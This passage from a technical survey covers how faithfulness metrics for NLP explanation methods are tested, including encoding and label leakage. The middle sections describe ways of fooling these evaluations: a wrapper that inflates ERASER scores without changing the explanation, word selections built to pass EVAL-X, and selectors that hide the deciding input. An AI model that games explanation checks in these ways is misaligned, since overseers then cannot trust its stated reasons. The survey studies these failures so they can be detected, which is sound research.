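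### One evaluator for every selection, or none

EVAL-X, a test designed to detect encoding, doesn't change the explained model. It trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked documents, like the one used for the inclusion curves of Jethani and colleagues. The same evaluator can test every explanation method and every length, whereas FRESH needs a new one for each. It also can't adapt to the patterns of a particular selection method, because it learns only from random masks. Hase and colleagues object that the evaluator is still a different classifier from the one that does the task, so its accuracy may be weak evidence of whether an explanation is faithful to the original classifier.

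Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, train nothing new. Instead of keeping or deleting whole words, they erase parts of each word's vector. If *a*ᵢ is the importance of word *i*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then each number in the word's vector survives with probability

- *a*ᵢ when they measure sufficiency
- 1 − *a*ᵢ when they measure comprehensiveness

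and becomes zero otherwise. For example, if "dull" has importance 0.75 and "plot" 0.25, the sufficiency test keeps about three quarters of the vector for "dull" and one quarter of the vector for "plot". The explained model then classifies this partly erased text. Unlike the ordinary scores, these depend on the importance of every word, and the tester doesn't have to choose a length for the selection.

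To compare the soft scores with the ordinary ones, Zhao and Aletras paired each explanation with random importance scores for the same text and counted how often the real explanation scored better. It did so in 46.2% of pairs with soft sufficiency and 34.9% with ordinary sufficiency. For comprehensiveness, the figures were 52.9% and 39.4%. The soft scores are a clear improvement, but three of the four figures are below the 50% expected by chance. This may be partly because ties count as failures, and scores limited to the range from 0 to 1 can easily tie. Heavily erased vectors are also rare in the explained model's training, so soft masking probably reduces the out-of-distribution problem without removing it.

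The table compares what each approach requires.

| Approach | Classifier to train | Training text | Number of trainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER scores | None | None | None |
| FRESH, keep and retrain | New evaluator | Selections only | One per method, length and seed |
| Remove and retrain | New classifier of the same type | Documents without the top-ranked parts | One per method, level and seed |
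| Recursive version | New classifier of the same type | The same, with a new ranking each round | About ten per method and seed |
| Masked training | The explained model itself | Whole documents and randomly masked copies | One, with up to about twice the usual work |
| EVAL-X | Separate evaluator | Randomly masked documents | One for all methods and lengths |
| Soft masking | None | None | None |

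### Better scores from the same explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how much the ERASER scores depend on a classifier's behaviour on fragments. On the Movies dataset, selecting the top 10% of words by attention, they raised the comprehensiveness score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the selections or the classifier's F1 of 92.4 on ordinary reviews.

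They did this by putting a wrapper around the classifier. The wrapper contains a detector, a second BERT model that learns to distinguish whole documents, selections on their own, and documents with the selection removed. For the two kinds of fragment, it also learns to recognise which class the original classifier predicted for the whole document. The wrapper then follows three rules:

- For a whole document, return the original classifier's answer.
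- For a selection from a document classified as *y*, return confidence 1 in *y*.
- For a document classified as *y* with its selection removed, return confidence 0 in *y*.

The explained model called the earlier review negative with confidence 0.90, and "the plot is dull" had a sufficiency score of 0.05 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.20. With a wrapper, the confidence becomes 1 on those words alone and 0 on the review without them, so the scores become −0.10 and 0.90. These are the best possible scores for that review, even though the explanation is the same.

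The table below shows the results for Movies. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of the sufficiency score, but the table uses the original sign, so lower is better.

| Selection method | Comprehensiveness before | After | Sufficiency before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
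| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Comprehensiveness changed much more because it had more room to improve. The original classifier's average confidence was still 77.7% without the selected words, so the wrapper could lower it a lot. It was already 85.8% on the selected words alone, which left less room to raise it. The scores don't reach their limits because the detector makes mistakes.

With the wrapper, random selections got a better comprehensiveness score than LIME did without it. The scores in the random row may be a copying error, since Hsia and colleagues print exactly the same four for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. The main result doesn't depend on that row.

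These results show that two classifiers can agree on every ordinary document and still get very different scores for the same explanations, which is another reason to compare explanation methods on one fixed classifier. They don't show that published scores are wrong, since nobody would build such a wrapper by accident. Masked training wouldn't prevent this kind of manipulation, because a developer could wrap a mask-trained classifier just as easily. Retraining would prevent it, because the wrapper doesn't change the selections, and a new evaluator trained on them would reach the same accuracy with or without it.

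### Do the two kinds of test agree?

Chrysostomou and Aletras found only four significant correlations between FRESH performance and scores computed on the explained model. Three of them came from classifiers tested on a different kind of review from the one they were trained on.

The 18 correlations that involve sufficiency suggest weak agreement overall. All but two are positive, and the median is about 0.3. The agreement depends heavily on the data. With classifiers trained on film and restaurant reviews, seven of the nine correlations were 0.65 or higher, but one was −0.67. With classifiers trained on Amazon product reviews, eight of the nine were below 0.25. Researchers therefore can't use the sufficiency score, which takes much less computation, to predict the result of the retrained test without first checking how well the two agree on their dataset.

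Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, found a similar conflict in text from later periods. They sorted six datasets by date, trained BERT on the older texts, and tested it on texts from the same period and from two later ones. On the later texts, sufficiency scores improved for some attribution methods and worsened for others. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports a more uniform pattern, with explanation fidelity declining slightly over four successive periods for every model compared.

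The two tests rank DeepLift and input × gradient, which multiplies each word's vector by its gradient, in opposite order. On AgNews, DeepLift's sufficiency was below that of random words in every period, while input × gradient scored above random. But new classifiers trained on DeepLift's selections did better than those trained on input × gradient's, and about as well as those trained on selections from scaled attention, which had the best sufficiency scores overall.

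One possible reason for the conflict was that FRESH uses gold labels and the sufficiency score doesn't. Zhao and colleagues therefore checked how often the new classifiers reproduced the explained model's own predictions, as in the test by Treviso and Martins, but the conflict remained. On later Yelp reviews, the classifier trained on DeepLift's selections matched the explained model about 80% of the time, compared with 55% for input × gradient. Zhao and colleagues conclude that sufficiency can't be trusted as a measure of faithfulness on later texts, and that it is doubtful even on texts from the training period.

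That conclusion assumes that retraining gives the better test. DeepLift may select words that the explained model uses in a full review but can't interpret in isolation, in which case the sufficiency score is misleading. But it may also select words that reveal the label even though the explained model never used them. The new classifier would still learn from those words, so the retrained test would be misleading. Training the explained model on masked reviews could help decide between these explanations. If DeepLift then overtook input × gradient on sufficiency, its low scores were probably due to the unfamiliar input. Zhao and colleagues used only classifiers trained without masking, so their results fit both explanations.

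Kamp and colleagues also found that sufficiency was a poor guide to a selection's value in training, but they used passages marked by people rather than by attribution methods. They trained their classifiers on the whole text instead of the selections alone, with an added penalty for attention to words outside the marked passages. Across four language models and six datasets, the clearest sign of a link between sufficiency and improvement was a correlation of −0.49 for BERT, which was in the expected direction but far from significant with only six data points.

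For individual texts, Kamp and colleagues often found the reverse of what they had expected. On the task where the penalty helped BERT most, BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the worst sufficiency scores than on the tenth with the best. They infer that the score mainly reflects the influence of the surrounding words, and they propose renaming it "contextual impact".

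Some of this pattern arises because the score uses the gold label. When a classifier is wrong about the full text, its confidence in the gold label is already low and can fall much less than when it is right, so the sufficiency score looks good. Using the predicted class would avoid this effect.

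## Can a selection reveal the label without showing the evidence?

A selection can predict a label without containing any evidence for it. Hsia and colleagues show this with the example of a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and selects a single punctuation mark as its explanation. It selects a full stop if its prediction is positive and a comma if it is negative. A classifier trained on these selections only has to learn which mark goes with which label. It will then reproduce the program's prediction for every review, and if those predictions are all correct, it will score 100% on the retrained sufficiency test. The random control doesn't reveal the problem, because a classifier trained on random punctuation marks would do little better than chance, and the program's selections would look excellent by comparison.

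Punctuation marks contain no evidence for the label, but a selector can still reveal the label through which mark it selects. This is called encoding, and it can happen even when the selection looks like a sensible explanation.

### Classify first, select afterwards

In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a similar system in which an ordinary classifier first predicts the sentiment from the whole text. A selector then keeps the first word if the prediction is positive and the first two words if it is negative. A second classifier learns to reproduce the prediction from the selected words, which only requires counting them. The system is as accurate as the first classifier and just as hard to understand, because the first classifier makes the decision before any words are selected.

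The same system is easy to disguise. The selector could keep the three most positive words after a positive prediction and the three most negative words after a negative one. A review that praises the photography and condemns the plot would yield either three compliments or three complaints, depending on a prediction made from the full text. A developer could also train one network to imitate the first classifier and the selector together, so that the finished system has no separate classifier to raise suspicion. Requiring comprehensive selections doesn't prevent this either, because the selector can keep all the relevant evidence and still add a signal that reveals the prediction.

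People are unlikely to notice such a signal by reading selections. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in SST sentences with near-synonyms. When the prediction stayed the same, the selection still changed in 23% of cases for a system like that of Lei and colleagues, and in 34% for one like that of Bastings, Aziz and Titov. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten examples and then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They matched 45 of 80 correctly, about as many as by guessing. This suggests that people couldn't tell if either system encoded its answers in its selections, though it doesn't prove that either does.

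Encoding can also arise unintentionally. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train a selector and a predictor together and penalise every selected part. They prove that if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many parts as there are classes, the best solution selects at most one part of each input. The selector classifies the input, and the predictor infers the label from the position of the selected part. When the input doesn't fully determine the label, different selections can encode different label probabilities.

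L2X, one of these methods, did almost exactly this with images of handwritten digits. Its predictor identified the digit from a single pixel with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a classifier that received the whole image. Each image has 784 pixels, far more than the ten positions needed to encode ten digits.

FRESH does not train the selector to encode the label in its selections, because the selector receives no error signal from the evaluator. But the evaluator trains on those selections, so it can still learn any code they happen to contain. Jethani and colleagues raise the same objection to the remove-and-retrain method.

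### A definition and three coin tosses

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers all these cases. Write *v* for the selected positions, *x*ᵥ for the text at those positions, and *E*ᵥ for a variable that is 1 if the method selected exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. A selection method encodes if, for some selections that it actually makes,

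p(*Y* | *x*ᵥ, *E*ᵥ = 1) ≠ p(*Y* | *x*ᵥ)

A selection encodes the label when knowing which parts the method selected helps predict it, even for someone who already knows what those parts contain. The program's choice to keep a full stop reveals the verdict, even though almost every review contains one and its presence alone reveals nothing about the sentiment. A method that always keeps the last sentence can't encode the label, because its choice never varies. Random selection can't either, because its choices have nothing to do with the label.

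Puli and colleagues' main example is less obvious than the one with punctuation marks. The input consists of three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, each a fair coin toss. The label equals *a* with probability 0.9 if *c* = 1, and equals *b* with probability 0.9 if *c* = 0. The third bit works like a remark in a review that shows which of two quoted opinions the reviewer shares.

A classifier that receives all three bits can be right 90% of the time. If a selection method uses *c* to keep only the bit that *c* points to, an evaluator trained on these selections is also right 90% of the time. It predicts that the label equals the bit it receives, whether that bit is *a* or *b*. Yet the selection never includes *c*, which is needed to determine which bit to trust. A method that always keeps *a* allows an accuracy of only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%, because *a* is irrelevant half the time.

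The 90% selection counts as encoding under the definition. If we know only that *a* = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. If we also know that the method selected *a*, then *c* must be 1, and the probability rises to 0.9.

Unlike the comma, the selected bit is real evidence, and only the reason for trusting it is missing. Such omissions could matter in medicine. In an example from Jethani and colleagues' 2021 paper, a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of death. An explanation that shows only the scan doesn't show why the scan was relevant. They prove that joint training with a penalty on length favours leaving out inputs like the blood test, which they call control flow features.

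Puli and colleagues show that remove and retrain gives the encoding selection in the three-bit example a perfect score, because the two remaining bits carry no information about the label. They extend this proof to FRESH, which they describe as scoring the text outside the selection, but Jain and colleagues train the evaluator on the selection itself. The conclusion still holds for the selected text, because a classifier trained on the selected bit alone is 90% accurate, the same as one trained on the full input. The retrained sufficiency test therefore also gives the encoding selection the best possible score.

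### Explaining the true label or the predicted one

LIME explains a particular class, and its highest-weighted words for "positive" differ from those for "negative", so the tester has to choose which class to explain. Jethani and colleagues (2023) show that this choice can leak the label, and that the effect depends on whether the tester uses the gold label or the model's prediction.

In an invented example, every review in a group contains both "lovely" and "dull". Half of the group is positive, and nothing else in the text helps to tell which half. Among reviews in general, 80% of those with "lovely" are positive and 80% of those with "dull" are negative. If the tester asks LIME to explain the gold label, it highlights "lovely" in the group's positive reviews and "dull" in its negative ones. An evaluator that predicts the label usually associated with the highlighted word is then right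 about every review in the group, although the full text allows only 50% accuracy.

If the tester uses LIME to explain the predicted class instead, the highlighted word matches the gold label only half the time. The evaluator falls back to 50% accuracy but still assigns 80% probability to its answers. Its average log-likelihood is (ln 0.8 + ln 0.2)/2 = −0.92, which is worse than the −0.69 it gets by assigning 50% probability on the full text.

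Jethani and colleagues prove both effects in general. Explaining the true label can raise the expected score above that of the full text. Explaining the predicted label can't do so on average if the evaluator is ideal, because the prediction contains nothing that wasn't already in the text. SelfExplain's phrases probably outscored the full text because real classifiers are not ideal. For single documents, however, explaining the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is. For example, if an explanation omits "denies" from the phrase "denies chest pain" in a discharge summary, a patient with a 55% chance of readmission may seem to have an 80% chance.

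Jethani and colleagues also tested this on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge summaries. Many methods scored higher with part of the input than with all of it when they explained the true label. An imperfect evaluator could produce the same pattern, so they compared these results with two methods that don't explain one particular class and therefore can't leak the label on average. Those two exceeded the full-input score only slightly, which suggests that leakage caused most of the excess in the others.

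A tester who uses LIME should have it explain the predicted class on every document. Having it explain the gold label instead on the held-out documents would inflate the score. Doing so only on the training documents would train the evaluator to rely on a signal that is missing from the held-out documents, which would probably lower the score.

With two classes, the tester can also avoid the problem by keeping the words with the largest weights regardless of sign. A word's weight for "negative" is its weight for "positive" with the sign reversed, so the selection is the same for both classes, and a word like "denies" can stay in. Ordinary attention weights can't leak the label in this way because they don't depend on a class, but scaled attention can, since it uses a gradient that the tester has to compute for some class.

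### An evaluator that can't learn the code

Jethani and colleagues (2021) introduced EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs. Each part of a training example is kept with probability one half, so the choice of parts carries no information about the label. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the evaluator learns p(*Y* | *x*ᵥ) for any set of positions *v*.

The table shows accuracy (%) on the handwritten digits. INVASE and BASE-X also train a selector and predictor together. REAL-X, the paper's own method, trains its selector with a predictor that learns only from random masks.

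| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing. When the task was to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 of these X-rays and nearly always put REAL-X first, giving it an average rank of 1.08.

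Random masks can cause problems with long documents. If each word of a 689-word review is kept with probability one half, nearly every training example keeps between 45% and 55% of the words. A selection of 64 consecutive tokens is very different from the evaluator's training examples, so a low score may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than encoding. Choosing a random share of text to keep for each example, as in the masked training that Madsen and colleagues used, would reduce this problem. Hiding whole segments rather than individual words would work even better for segment selections.

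The three-bit example shows another weakness. The table gives the accuracy of a retrained evaluator and the log-likelihood from an ideal EVAL-X evaluator (closer to zero is better).

| Selection | Encodes? | Retrained accuracy | EVAL-X log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bits | No | 90% | −0.33 |
| *c* and the bit it points to | No | 90% | −0.33 |
| Only the bit that *c* points to | Yes | 90% | −0.44 |
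| Always *a* | No | 70% | −0.61 |
| Always *c* | No | 50% | −0.69 |

EVAL-X assigns only 70% probability to its answer given the selected bit, though the answer is right 90% of the time. This underconfidence lowers its log-likelihood, so the encoding selection doesn't get the best score. Puli and colleagues prove that no encoding selection can. But this only works if the test uses log-likelihood. If a tester reports EVAL-X's accuracy instead, as in the digit experiment, the encoding selection gets 90% and nothing seems wrong.

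Even with log-likelihood, the encoding selection scores better than always keeping *a*, which doesn't encode the label. If the selection can contain only one bit, no other selection scores higher than the encoding one. Someone who uses EVAL-X to search for the best short explanation can therefore end up with one that encodes the label.

### Passing EVAL-X with word counts

Hsia and colleagues attacked EVAL-X directly, using the film reviews from ERASER. Their first method takes the explained model's predicted label and keeps the words that are most typical of it in the training set. For each word in the review, it calculates

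(frequency of the word under the predicted label) / (frequency of the word under the other label)

and keeps the *k* words with the highest ratios. Apart from the predicted label, it uses no information about the model. Hsia and colleagues count an explanation as detected if EVAL-X's accuracy is more than 10% below that of the original model, which was 92.5%.

| Words kept | EVAL-X accuracy (%) |
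|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 |
| 5 | 77.6 |
| 10 | 83.7 |
| 20 | 89.4 |
| 50 | 91.7 |
| 100 | 92.4 |

EVAL-X detects the selections of one and five words, but those of ten or more pass, with ten words passing only narrowly. The ten-word score is an average over five evaluators that differ only in random seed, and its standard deviation is 5.4 points, so some of those evaluators may well have detected the method.

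The second method exploits the evaluator, EVAL-X. Anyone with access to it can look for a single word that makes it output the explained model's predicted label and present that word as the explanation. EVAL-X's output then matches the model's every time. For the case without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of EVAL-X and selected words by a vote among them. The real evaluator's accuracy was 80.0% with ten words and 91.0% with a hundred.

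One attack chooses words because they trigger the evaluator, and these may mean nothing to a reader, like the comma. The other chooses words by frequency. These words are real signs of sentiment, and EVAL-X correctly links them to the label, but the selection leaves out the evidence for the other label. In a mixed review with a positive prediction, the method keeps the compliments and drops the complaints, as the disguised selector of Zheng and colleagues does. EVAL-X can't detect this from accuracy because the selected words do predict the label the method uses them to convey.

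### Subtracting a penalty for encoding

Puli and colleagues propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X log-likelihood:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × φ

φ is the average, over the selections that the method makes, of the mutual information I(*E*ᵥ; *Y* | *x*ᵥ). It measures how much the uncertainty about the label falls when someone who knows the text at certain positions also learns whether the method selected them. It is zero for a method that doesn't encode and positive for one that does. The constant α sets the weight of the penalty, and Puli and colleagues use 20.

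In the three-bit example, the uncertainty about the label is 0.611 for someone who knows only that *a* = 1. Learning that the method selected *a* lowers it to 0.325, while learning that the method selected *b* raises it to 0.693. The two selections are equally likely, so the average is 0.509 and φ = 0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102. The encoding selection's score drops from −0.44 to −0.44 − 20 × 0.102 = −2.48. The non-encoding selections keep their EVAL-X scores, so even always showing *c*, which is useless, now ranks above the encoding selection.

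With the penalty, a score below −0.69 also indicates encoding, provided the estimates are accurate. An evaluator that receives no input and assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two equally common labels scores −0.69, and a selection without encoding can't score lower.

To estimate φ, Puli and colleagues train another classifier to predict whether the method selected certain positions, given the text at those positions. The classifier does this with and without the label. If the label improves the prediction, the selection encodes information about the label.

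The scores were tested on images made of four patches. The left half of each image was blue or red, and the right half showed two animals, one above the other. If the colour was blue, the upper animal determined the label, "dog" or "cat". If it was red, the lower animal did. Higher scores are better in all three columns.

| Patches shown | Encodes? | Remove and retrain | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
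| The colour and the animal it points to | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The animal the colour points to, without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that most favours the predicted label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

Remove and retrain gives two of the three encoding selections the same score as the best honest selection. EVAL-X ranks the best honest selection first but puts those two above the other honest selection. Only STRIPE-X places all three encoding selections below −0.69. The patch that most favours the predicted label most closely resembles the word selections of Hsia and colleagues, so STRIPE-X should in principle detect those word selections too.

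In the same experiment, when REAL-X could select only one patch, it chose the animal that the colour indicated and left out the colour on every image. In the 2021 experiments on artificial data, where it could select more inputs, it always included the control flow feature, while the other three methods did so between 24% and 62% of the time. Random masks prevent the predictor from learning a code, but a selection can still leave out evidence if it is too small to hold all of it.

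STRIPE-X is proven to score any encoding selection below every non-encoding one if α is large enough, but an α of 20 may not always be enough. With two equally common labels, 20 is certain to work if φ is above about 0.035, but it may miss weaker encoding. A larger α would detect more of it but would also magnify errors in the estimate of φ and could wrongly penalize non-encoding selections.

The estimate is harder to make for text because there are so many possible selections. There are more than 10²¹ ways to choose ten words from a 689-word review, so a method may never select the same positions twice, leaving the classifier almost nothing to learn from. When Puli and colleagues applied STRIPE-X to selections written by the language model Llama 3, they used short artificial reviews and only the five most common selections. STRIPE-X would be much more practical for the segment tests of Wang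 and colleagues than for scattered words, because a review cut into a dozen segments has only a dozen possible one-segment selections.

### Attention and LIME were never trained to signal

Selections made by attention or LIME can encode the label, even though neither method is trained to communicate it to an evaluator. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) proves that a method avoids every kind of leak only if the probability of making a particular selection depends solely on the selected content, not on the label or anything left out. Attention and LIME both violate this condition because whether a word ranks first depends on the other words in the document.

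For text, this condition is so strict that even a careful human annotator would violate it, because picking the most telling sentence in a review involves comparing it with the others. Even a rule that scores each segment separately and keeps only those above zero will leak information, since a reader can infer that every hidden segment scored zero or less. The condition also forbids leaks about the hidden text that have no bearing on the label, which Puli and colleagues' definition permits. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of an evaluator's accuracy comes from encoding than whether a method leaks at all.

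Oosterhuis and colleagues offer a method that meets the condition. It starts with the whole input hidden and reveals it in steps. Each decision about what to reveal next, or whether to stop, uses only what is already visible, and whatever is revealed stays visible. The first step must therefore be the same for every document. This could suit medical records whose first entry is always the patient's temperature. For film reviews, the method could always start with the last segment and then decide whether to reveal another. But this method replaces the existing selection method and can't show whether a selection made by attention or LIME encodes the label.

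An ordinary ranking of words can encode the label. Suppose 200 reviews contain the word "slow". The 100 that also contain "superb" are all positive, and the other 100 are all negative. Within this group, "slow" alone doesn't predict the label. A method that keeps only the most important word would probably keep "superb" in the positive reviews and "slow" in the negative ones. An evaluator retrained on these selections would then learn that "slow" means "negative" and be right every time. Its predictions would depend on the absence of "superb", which the selection doesn't show. This is milder than the comma example, because a reader who knows that the method always shows the strongest word can draw the same conclusion.

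Attention can also produce the encoding selection in the three-bit example. A network can put all its attention weight on *a* if *c* = 1 and on *b* if *c* = 0, then predict that the label equals the bit with the weight. This network is as accurate as possible, and training for accuracy alone could produce it. Selecting its top-weighted bit gives the encoding selection, which leaves out *c*. Puli and colleagues give a different construction to show that attention can encode, but it doesn't work as printed. In their data, the number at a position is nonzero exactly when the method selects that position. The number therefore reveals the selection, so nothing is encoded by their own definition.

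LIME does the same if it may keep only one part. Take *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1, and assume that the explained model averages over both possible values of any missing bit. Its confidence that the label is 1 is then:

| Bits kept | Confidence | Bits kept | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | *a* and *b* | 0.5 |
| *a* | 0.7 | *a* and *c* | 0.9 |
| *b* | 0.3 | *b* and *c* | 0.5 |
| *c* | 0.5 | All three | 0.9 |

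If all eight copies count equally, a bit's weight in the linear model is the average confidence with that bit minus the average without it. This gives 0.30 for *a*, 0.20 for *c* and −0.10 for *b*. If *b* is also 1, the weights are 0.30 for *a*, 0.10 for *b* and 0 for *c*. So *a* ranks first whenever *c* = 1, and by symmetry *b* ranks first whenever *c* = 0. Keeping only the top-ranked bit gives the encoding selection.

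When LIME can select two bits, its selection no longer encodes the label. If *a* and *b* disagree, it keeps *c* and the bit that *c* points to. If they agree, it keeps *a* and *b*, and *c* makes no difference to the label. REAL-X had the same problem with a short limit, since allowing only one patch forced it to leave out the colour. Very short selections are risky even for methods whose objectives don't reward signalling the label.

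Several features of the usual text test limit how much a selection can leak the label. Segments of a fixed length rule out codes based on the number of words. FastText averages its word vectors, so it can't tell which part of the review a segment came from, and any code has to be in the words themselves. The evaluator also has to learn the code from the training selections, and the experiment on long film reviews had only about 1,800 of them. A code that arises by accident may be too irregular to learn from so few.

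The inclusion curves for the discharge summaries, which Jethani and colleagues built with a randomly masked evaluator, also give some direct evidence on LIME. SHAP-KL, a method designed to reflect the probabilities of all classes instead of favouring one, scored −0.618 against LIME's −0.614, and the confidence intervals overlap. LIME's performance therefore doesn't collapse under such an evaluator the way L2X's did. But the choice of method made little difference on this task, so the task is a weak test of how much any method's selections encode the label.

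A tester could measure the effect by scoring the same selections with two evaluators of the same type, one trained on those selections and the other on randomly chosen segments of the same length. The second evaluator cannot learn a code from random segments. The random control needs only one score because its two evaluators would be the same. If the segments selected by attention scored 77% with the first evaluator and 76% with the second, encoding could account for very little of attention's lead over random selection. If the second score were 66%, most of the lead would depend on training with attention's selections. The first evaluator might have learned a code, or it might have learned more because the selected segments are rich in evidence. The tester could estimate φ for those segments to distinguish between these explanations.

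## Does high accuracy mean the original model relied on the selected text?

High accuracy on the selected segments shows only that they contain information about the label. The explained model may have used that information or something else in the document, and the retrained sufficiency test doesn't distinguish between these cases. For a given set of selections, the score depends on the selected text, the gold labels and the evaluator, so replacing the explained model with a completely different one wouldn't change it. Wang and colleagues, however, treat high accuracy as a sign that the segments can recover the original model's prediction.

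### An opinion and a score

Suppose every film review in a dataset contains an opinion sentence, such as "I loved every minute", and a score, such as "8/10". Half the reviews are positive. The opinion sentence alone predicts the right label for 95% of reviews. The score alone predicts it for 90%, because some reviewers are unusually generous or harsh. The two kinds of error are independent. The explained model uses only the score, so it is right 90% of the time.

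A new classifier is right 95% of the time when trained on the opinion sentences, which the original model doesn't use, but only 90% of the time when trained on the scores, which the model does use. The retrained test therefore ranks the wrong explanation higher. Comparing against random segments doesn't correct this, because most of them contain neither clue and both selections beat them easily.

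Editing the reviews would reveal the mistake. Deleting "I loved every minute" never changes the model's prediction, but changing "8/10" to "2/10" does.

The same split appears in work on Shapley values, which divide a model's output among the parts of the input. A part's share is the average change in the output when that part is added, taken over every order in which the parts could be added. The calculation requires a rule for filling in the parts that haven't been added yet. The *interventional* rule fills them in without regard to the text already added, while the *observational* rule uses text that usually accompanies it.

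Take a review with a positive opinion and a high score, and let the model's output be 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". With nothing visible, the expected output is 0.5. Under the interventional rule, it stays at 0.5 when the opinion appears, because the model still has no score to read. Under the observational rule, it rises to 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, because positive opinions usually come with high scores. The shares are then:

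| Rule for hidden text | Opinion sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0.50 |
| Observational | 0.18 | 0.32 |

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither rule is better in general and that the choice depends on the application. Their two cases are credit risk and biological discovery. A lender explaining a refusal needs to know what its model used. A biologist may care more about which measurements carry information about a disease, whether or not a particular model used them. The retrained test suits the biologist's question because the evaluator learns which labels usually go with the selected text.

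### Gold labels or the model's own predictions

A faithful explanation can also score badly because the model it explains is inaccurate. Suppose a second model reads only the lead actor's name and is right 60% of the time, and its errors are independent of the other clues. The table shows how accurate an ideal evaluator would be with each selection.

| Explained model reads | Selection | Accuracy on gold labels | Agreement with explained model |
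|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Opinion sentence | 95% | 86% |
| Score | Score | 90% | 100% |
| Actor's name | Opinion sentence | 95% | 59% |
| Actor's name | Actor's name | 60% | 100% |

Someone investigating why the second model fails needs to see the actor's name, but scoring against gold labels ranks the name as the worst explanation in the table. *Explanation Bias is a Product* notes that researchers have paid little attention to how even the ordinary sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores behave on models that perform poorly.

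When the classifier is scored against the model's predictions, as in Treviso and Martins, the faithful selection scores highest for both models. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, but a classifier trained only on the opinion sentences still reaches 86% agreement with a model that ignores them, which would look like a good result without the faithful selection for comparison.

The original model's predictions match the gold labels wherever the model is right, so a classifier's scores against the two can differ by no more than the model's error rate, which is small for an accurate model. On IMDB, Treviso and Martins' network was right on 91.79% of reviews. A classifier given only the text selected by attention scored 93.06% against the network's predictions and 89.46% against the gold labels. On each of the five datasets, the two measures ranked random, gradient, erasure and attention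 selections in the same order.

Agreement on the documents that the explained model gets wrong would be more revealing. In the example, an evaluator that uses opinion sentences agrees with the score-based model on only 5% of that model's errors, while one that uses scores agrees on all of them. Even this measure fails if the sentences and scores are misleading in the same documents, for instance because sarcastic reviewers write a glowing sentence and add a sarcastic score.

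To infer from a new classifier's agreement with the original model that the original relied on the selected text, we need what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They say existing tests depend on this assumption, but they leave open whether it is valid. For example, if the opinions in reviews always matched the scores, a model that reads opinions and one that reads scores would agree on every review despite working differently.

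Treviso and Martins' experiments show that agreement can be high without evidence that the classifier used the selected words. They trained an explainer and an evaluator together to maximise agreement with a classifier. To discourage the explainer from encoding the classifier's prediction in arbitrary words, they banned very common words and, by the end of training, hid the prediction from the explainer 80% of the time. On 200 IMDB reviews, the evaluator agreed with the classifier 98.5% of the time using an average of 2.7 words, compared with 93.0% using five words chosen by attention.

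On 200 sentence pairs from SNLI, the evaluator agreed with the classifier 93.5% of the time when the trained explainer selected the words, up from 76.5% with attention. But people who read the selections agreed with the classifier only 58.0% of the time, down from 72.0% with attention. The explainer had learned to select words that worked for one particular evaluator. Its training also rewarded it for predicting the classifier's internal state, but included no test of whether the classifier used the selected words.

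### Filling in the hidden text

Running the explained model on the selection brings that model back into the test. The result then depends on what replaces the hidden text. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three versions of sufficiency, all of which compare the model with its own original prediction. The score-reading model shows how they differ when the tester keeps only "I loved every minute":

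- **Baseline sufficiency** uses a fixed filler, such as mask tokens. Without a score, the model falls back on some default. If the default is "positive", the opinion sentence appears sufficient for every positive prediction, and so would any other sentence.
- **Probabilistic sufficiency** draws the hidden text from a chosen distribution and requires the prediction to survive with a certain probability. If the draws reflect what usually accompanies the opinion, the prediction survives 86% of the time and passes an 80% threshold.
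- **Robust sufficiency** requires the prediction to survive every replacement within a chosen range. If the range includes "2/10", the opinion sentence fails.

Only robust sufficiency reliably rejects the sentence here. But it can be too strict for ordinary text, because replacing the unselected text with something like "I take all of that back" could change the prediction for almost any selection. It is also computationally demanding. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient selection for a neural network is NP-complete even in the baseline version, so no known method does it efficiently in general. The robust version is believed to be harder.

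### When several passages are enough

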